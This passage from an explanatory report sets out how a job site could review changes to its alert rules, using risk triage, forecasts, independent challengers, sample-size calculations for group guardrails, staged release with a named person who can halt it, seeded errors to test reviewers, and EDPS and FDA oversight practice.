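| 8. Compare the forecast with the outcome | Experiments on forecasting | 2 hours |

### Deciding how much review a change needs

A site that makes 1,000 changes a month can't put them all through eight steps. Someone has to sort them by how badly a mistake would hurt a person, how many people it could affect and whether the site could undo the damage.

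Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls reversibility the most important criterion for deciding what a machine may do without approval, because it "converts an error into a cost". His article is about software security and reports no new experiment. The reasoning also applies here, but the team needs to ask whether it can reverse a change's effect on people as well as the code. Engineers can switch the alert rule off in minutes, but by then some of the vacancies that users missed will have closed.

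| Change | Harm if it goes wrong | People affected | Can the site undo the harm? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New button colour | Trivial | 1,000,000 | Yes | Automated tests |
| Alerts at 9am instead of 7am | Small | 1,000,000 | Mostly | Steps 4 and 5 |
| No alerts for unlikely repliers | Missed jobs | 100,000 | Often not | All eight steps |

The team that wants to launch a change shouldn't decide alone how much review it needs, since the team has a reason to call the change minor. A fixed rule would help, such as requiring a full review for any change that stops a service for some users, however small the change looks. Someone independent can also recheck a random sample of the changes that teams have called minor.

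### A forecast and an outside challenge

Before the test, the team writes one page on who will stop receiving something, what they use it for and what the team expects to happen to them. For the alert rule, the team might write that 100,000 users will get no alerts, some of whom may use them to find vacancies and then apply to employers directly. A premortem could add more possibilities.

Each of the five team members then privately forecasts the losing group's application rate, which is now 20%. Suppose they write 20%, 19%, 19%, 18% and 18%, an average of 18.8%. The forecasting experiments support averaging, and the Farsight study gives some support for prompting people to think about who might be affected. Neither the experiments nor the study measured how well people predict a loss to one group.

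The challenger should be someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, ideally someone who has relied on job alerts while unemployed. The EDPS recommends a "four-eyes" check for critical decisions, where a second person examines the first person's decision. The two can work in sequence, or in parallel without knowing each other's conclusions. Parallel work is better for finding harms, because a challenger who reads the team's page first will probably think along the same lines. The job site could give the challenger only the rule and ask her to write her own list of harms.

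A second person helps less if both people have the same blind spots. Suppose the team overlooks a harm in 20% of its changes, and the challenger misses 30% of harms in general. If their mistakes were independent, a harm would get past both of them in 6% of changes. If she misses 80% of the harms that the team overlooks, a harm gets past both in 16% of changes. Ghanem cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. He argues that AI models with shared training data or a common base model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so asking an AI to review a change that a related model wrote may add little. This is still a hypothesis for the full chain of building, defending and testing software.

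The challenger also needs enough access and influence to be useful. According to the EDPS, when Ofqual was preparing its grading algorithm, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Suppose the job site's challenger objects that people who never reply to alerts may still read them, and proposes sending these people a weekly summary of vacancies instead of nothing. The team tests its original rule anyway, and the application rate falls to 11% in the group that stops receiving alerts. The team then adopts the weekly summary.

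### How large a test the guardrail needs

The team expects the weekly summary to do much less harm, but decides that a fall from 20% to 18% in the group's application rate would be too much. On full release, that would mean 2,000 fewer applicants a month. To find out how many of the group's members each arm of the test needs, the team can use the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

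Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two application rates, 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For rates of 20% and 18%, the square is about 7.85, the sum in brackets is 0.16 + 0.1476 = 0.3076, and the squared difference is 0.0004. This gives about 6,000 members per arm. Because the group is 10% of users, an arm drawn at random from the whole site needs about 60,000 users.

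| Fall in the group's application rate | Group members per arm | All users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 11% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 20% to 18% | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 20% to 19% | 24,600 | 246,000 |

The original test had 50,000 users per arm, only about 5,000 of them from this group. That was more than enough to detect a nine-percentage-point fall, but a test of that size would miss a two-point fall about 28% of the time.

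Alternatively, the team can use the site's model to identify the losing group in advance and pick 6,000 of its members for each arm. Measuring the harm then takes 12,000 users instead of 120,000, although the team still needs other users to measure the benefit. This doesn't work for groups that the site can't identify beforehand.

The team must also decide what to do if the result is unclear. A small test that finds no significant fall doesn't show that the change is safe. With a guardrail like Spotify's, the team has to show that the loss is smaller than two points. With 5,000 members per arm and a one-sided 5% level, a harmless change would pass about 80% of the time, and one that causes a true two-point loss for the group would pass only 5% of the time. Under this rule, a test that is too small will block more good changes but won't let more harmful ones through.

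Checking many groups also means either more false alarms or a larger test. If the team checks ten groups at the 5% level and the change affects none of them, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the groups don't overlap. Dividing the 5% by ten brings that chance down to about 5%, but raises the number of members needed from about 6,000 to 10,200 per arm in each group. Even with this correction, directly comparing how much two groups had gained gave a false discovery rate of about 81% in simulations by Friedberg and colleagues, which is why LinkedIn uses a different statistic. The job site would do better to choose a few groups that the change could plausibly harm, compare each with its own control group, and leave the search for unexpected inequality to a separate check like LinkedIn's.

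### Releasing in stages and being able to stop

In the first month, the site gives the revised rule to 1% of users and compares them with an equally large control group. With about 1,000 members of the losing group in each arm, the team can reliably detect a fall of about five points. A test of this size would have exposed the original rule but could miss a two-point fall. In the second month, the site extends the revised rule to 6% of users, or 60,000 people, which is enough to check the two-point guardrail.

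In the third month it could give the rule to everyone in a few cities that together have 20% of its users, to see the effect of competition for the same vacancies. Comparing cities is less precise because there are few of them and they differ in other ways. I know of no evidence that this third stage would catch enough problems to justify the extra month.

If the revised rule keeps the one-point gain for the other 900,000 users, a full release would produce 9,000 more applicants a month. Staged release gives up about 25,000 of them over the three months. But releasing the original rule to everyone would have reduced applicants in the losing group by 9,000 a month until somebody noticed. Delaying full release by three months makes sense only for changes that could do serious harm.

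The team writes its stop conditions before the first stage. It might stop if the group's application rate is significantly lower, if users report that their alerts have disappeared, or if the data stop arriving. The more often the team checks the results, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If it tests the accumulating data five times, each at the 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a harmless change. The team can use a stricter threshold for each check, or accept more false alarms because a pause does less harm than missing a real problem.

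One named person should have the power to stop the release without asking the team. In Robodebt, the lawyers who found the fault had no such power. Ghanem recommends halt drills, in which the organisation records how long stopping takes. At the job site, the reviewer could order a small test to be switched off without warning and time how long it takes until every user is getting alerts again. She also needs a deputy to cover her holidays, and a director who overrules her should have to give written reasons. Case reports show that harm can follow when nobody has this power, but they don't measure how many good releases such a person would stop needlessly, so the site should count those.

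### Notice, appeal and repair

The site can tell affected users that it has replaced their alerts with a weekly summary because they rarely reply, and give them a button to get the alerts back. The button takes much less staff time than written appeals. If 3% of the 100,000 users wrote in and each message took five minutes to answer, the site would need 250 hours. Agencies that decide on benefits can't offer a button, so they need to set aside staff time for appeals.

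One weakness of notice here is that it goes to the people who rarely respond to messages. Many of them may not read it, so the site can't treat a small number of complaints as evidence that nobody minds.

The EDPS recommends feedback forms, clear appeal mechanisms, anonymous reporting and telling people what changed because of their feedback. These recommendations are sensible, but the EDPS gives no data on how well they work. Robodebt shows that successful appeals can leave a bad rule in place. The site should therefore record the cause of each complaint and reopen the change review if, say, 50 people report the same problem.

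Repair can only be partial. The site can restore a user's alerts and send them any missed vacancies that are still open, but it can't reopen the ones that have closed.

### Comparing the forecast with the outcome

On average, the team forecast a fall of 1.2 points under the original rule, but the actual fall was nine. The team had assumed that people who didn't reply didn't use their alerts, which is useful to know when judging future proposals. Keeping each person's forecast also shows whose judgement deserves more weight, as in the button-pressing experiment. Recording forecasts and comparing them with results takes very little time, but teams tend to skip it because their next launch doesn't depend on it. The reviewer who can halt releases could keep the records and set a date for each comparison.

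### Testing case reviewers with seeded errors

After the release, the site's case reviewers still check individual alerts, and the site needs to know how many bad ones they catch. Suppose it plants 100 known errors among 10,000 real cases over a month. One might be an alert for a night job addressed to a user who asked for day jobs only. The site must block any planted error the reviewers miss before it reaches a user. If the reviewers correct 40, the measured catch rate is 40%.

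Chance alone could easily have made this number higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from roughly 31% to 50%, so a drop to 35 the next month would be no reason to blame the reviewers. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take around 370 seeded errors.

The site also needs to measure the false override rate, using cases it knows are correct. If reviewers reverse three out of 100 such cases, the rate is 3%, with an interval from 1% to 8.5%. Review raises accuracy only if the system's error rate is above a certain threshold. Even if the catch rate is exactly 40%, this interval puts the threshold anywhere between 2% and 18%, which is too wide a range to be useful. With 1,000 known-correct cases and 30 reversals, the threshold is between about 5% and 10%. But confirming that 1,000 cases are correct takes about 83 hours at five minutes each.

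Seeded errors can be badly misleading if they are too obvious. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and the manager plants equal numbers of each, although only a tenth of the system's real errors are obvious:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seeded errors | 35 of 50 caught | 5 of 50 caught | 40% |
| 100 real errors | 7 of 10 caught | 9 of 90 caught | 16% |

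The true catch rate is far below the 31% to 50% interval, which accounts for chance but not for planting the wrong kind of error. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override 3% of its correct decisions, the manager will calculate that review raises accuracy by 1.3 percentage points when it actually lowers it by 1.1.

To reveal this problem, Ghanem proposes dividing reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. Here the ratio is 84% divided by 60%, or 1.4. A ratio above 1 means the planted errors make reviewers look better than they are.

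To estimate the ratio, the site needs real errors. It could take cases whose errors came to light through complaints, remove the corrections and put the cases back in the queue. These errors are probably easier to spot than average, because somebody has already noticed them. A better but slower method is to have an expert re-examine a random sample of cases that reviewers have already approved. The site should also change its seeded errors regularly, since reviewers may learn to recognise them.

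### How the EU supervisor's measures compare

Most of the measures the EDPS recommended in 2025 are meant to improve case review. It wants reviewers to have enough time and to be able to override a system without fearing the consequences. It wants their training to include examples of the system's failures, citing research showing that this can reduce automation bias. It also recommends regular external audits of how people use the system. One such audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That is a reason to investigate, but an override rate can't show whether the police were right to agree.

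The EDPS suggests short checks during reviewers' work to keep them alert. One example is Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to the X-ray images that security screeners examine and immediately shows them whether they spotted each one. The job site's seeded errors could give reviewers the same feedback, as well as giving the manager a catch rate. But this would reveal which cases were planted, so the site would need new ones more often.

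The EDPS accepts that reviewers may examine a sample when there are too many decisions to check, but warns that sampling usually happens after the decisions have taken effect and leaves everyone outside the sample unprotected. If a fault affects 1% of 10,000 decisions and reviewers check 300 at random, they will probably see about three of the 100 affected cases, which may not look like a pattern. The EDPS recommends checking more decisions where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

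The EDPS also endorses ideas from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who argues that organisations should design oversight to allow for overseers being mistaken or biased. He recommends that they justify a system in writing, rotate its overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of tests of human oversight. These ideas are closer to change review, and the job site could adopt most of them. For example, it could give the power to halt releases to a different person every year. But the EDPS focuses on people overseeing a running system and does not set out how to test each later change to it.

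### The FDA's change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for exactly that. A company that makes a medical device normally needs new permission before it makes a significant change. For AI this could mean applying again each time the company retrains its model. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company can instead ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The plan has three parts:

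- a description of each change the company expects to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing it, with criteria it must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control those risks.

According to an FDA staff webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a change that is in the plan, follows the protocol and meets the criteria doesn't need another FDA review. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the company must follow the plan exactly. If it uses a different test from the one in the protocol, it will probably need a new submission, even if the change itself was in the plan. The FDA also expects that changes to the plan itself will generally need its approval. It recommends that companies tell users that a device has such a plan and describe the changes they have made, for example in a version history.

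*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the system detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that the system correctly clears). The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and also had to confirm that it was no worse for subgroups than the old version. They couldn't relax these criteria after seeing the results.

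These plans are optional. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. The FDA issued its first final guidance on the plans only in December 2024, so the figure is weak evidence of current demand.

The job site could write a similar plan for routine changes. Its engineers might be free to adjust the reply-score threshold within a narrow range if a test shows that applications fall by less than two points in each group, including among people whose alerts become less frequent. Stopping alerts would fall outside the plan and need a full review. This would save a lot of time, because reviewers would examine the plan carefully once instead of looking briefly at every adjustment. The plan itself would be an important design decision, because if its criteria left out the people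 who lose alerts, every change made under it could repeat that mistake.

The FDA is independent and can refuse permission, whereas the job site would be approving its own plan. Tests like Fibresolve's also measure whether a diagnosis is accurate, not whether the patient then gets treatment. Some downstream consequences can appear only after release.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, whose outputs vary and are harder to test in advance (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. This trade is reasonable only if someone is watching the right outcomes and can withdraw the device quickly, and if patients can recover from the harm done in the meantime.

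### Whether review becomes paperwork

A process with eight steps may well turn into paperwork. Engineers learn which answers avoid further questions, and busy reviewers sign whatever looks complete. Meta's former director of responsible innovation said this had happened with some of the company's self-assessments, and the EDPS warns that oversight can become a "procedural formality". Adding more questions to the form would make the problem worse.

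Reviewing fewer changes would leave more time for each review. By the estimates in the first table, a full review takes about 35 hours of staff time. If 20 of the site's 1,000 monthly changes need one, the reviews would take 700 hours a month, the work of four to five full-time staff. Spread over all 1,000 changes, the same hours would allow 42 minutes each, enough to complete a form but not to recruit an outside challenger or analyse the results by group. Ghanem similarly hypothesises that auditing a sample of low-risk automated actions will catch more errors than requiring a person to approve each one. This would be wrong if reviewers still caught the same share of errors as the number of approvals grew.

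The site should also check whether review changes anything, by counting how many proposals reviewers altered, delayed or stopped in a year. A count of zero would be suspicious, but it could also mean that teams had stopped proposing harmful changes because they expected a review. To tell the difference, the site could seed an error by submitting a disguised version of an old change that did harm, described using only what people knew at the time. Somebody would have to make sure that the disguised change could never go live.

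The site won't have many old changes like this, so it can't measure the catch rate precisely. If reviewers stopped four out of ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 69%. But if they approved a disguised version of the original alert rule, the site would know that its review form doesn't make people ask who will stop receiving something.

The same records can show which steps to drop. Suppose the outside challenge has changed nothing in 50 full reviews, while the group guardrails have stopped six proposals. The site might reasonably move the challenger's eight hours to data analysis. But a step that changed nothing in 50 reviews could still matter in up to about 6% of future ones, or roughly one a month at this site. Whether to keep spending 160 hours of staff time a month on the step depends on how serious the harms would be.
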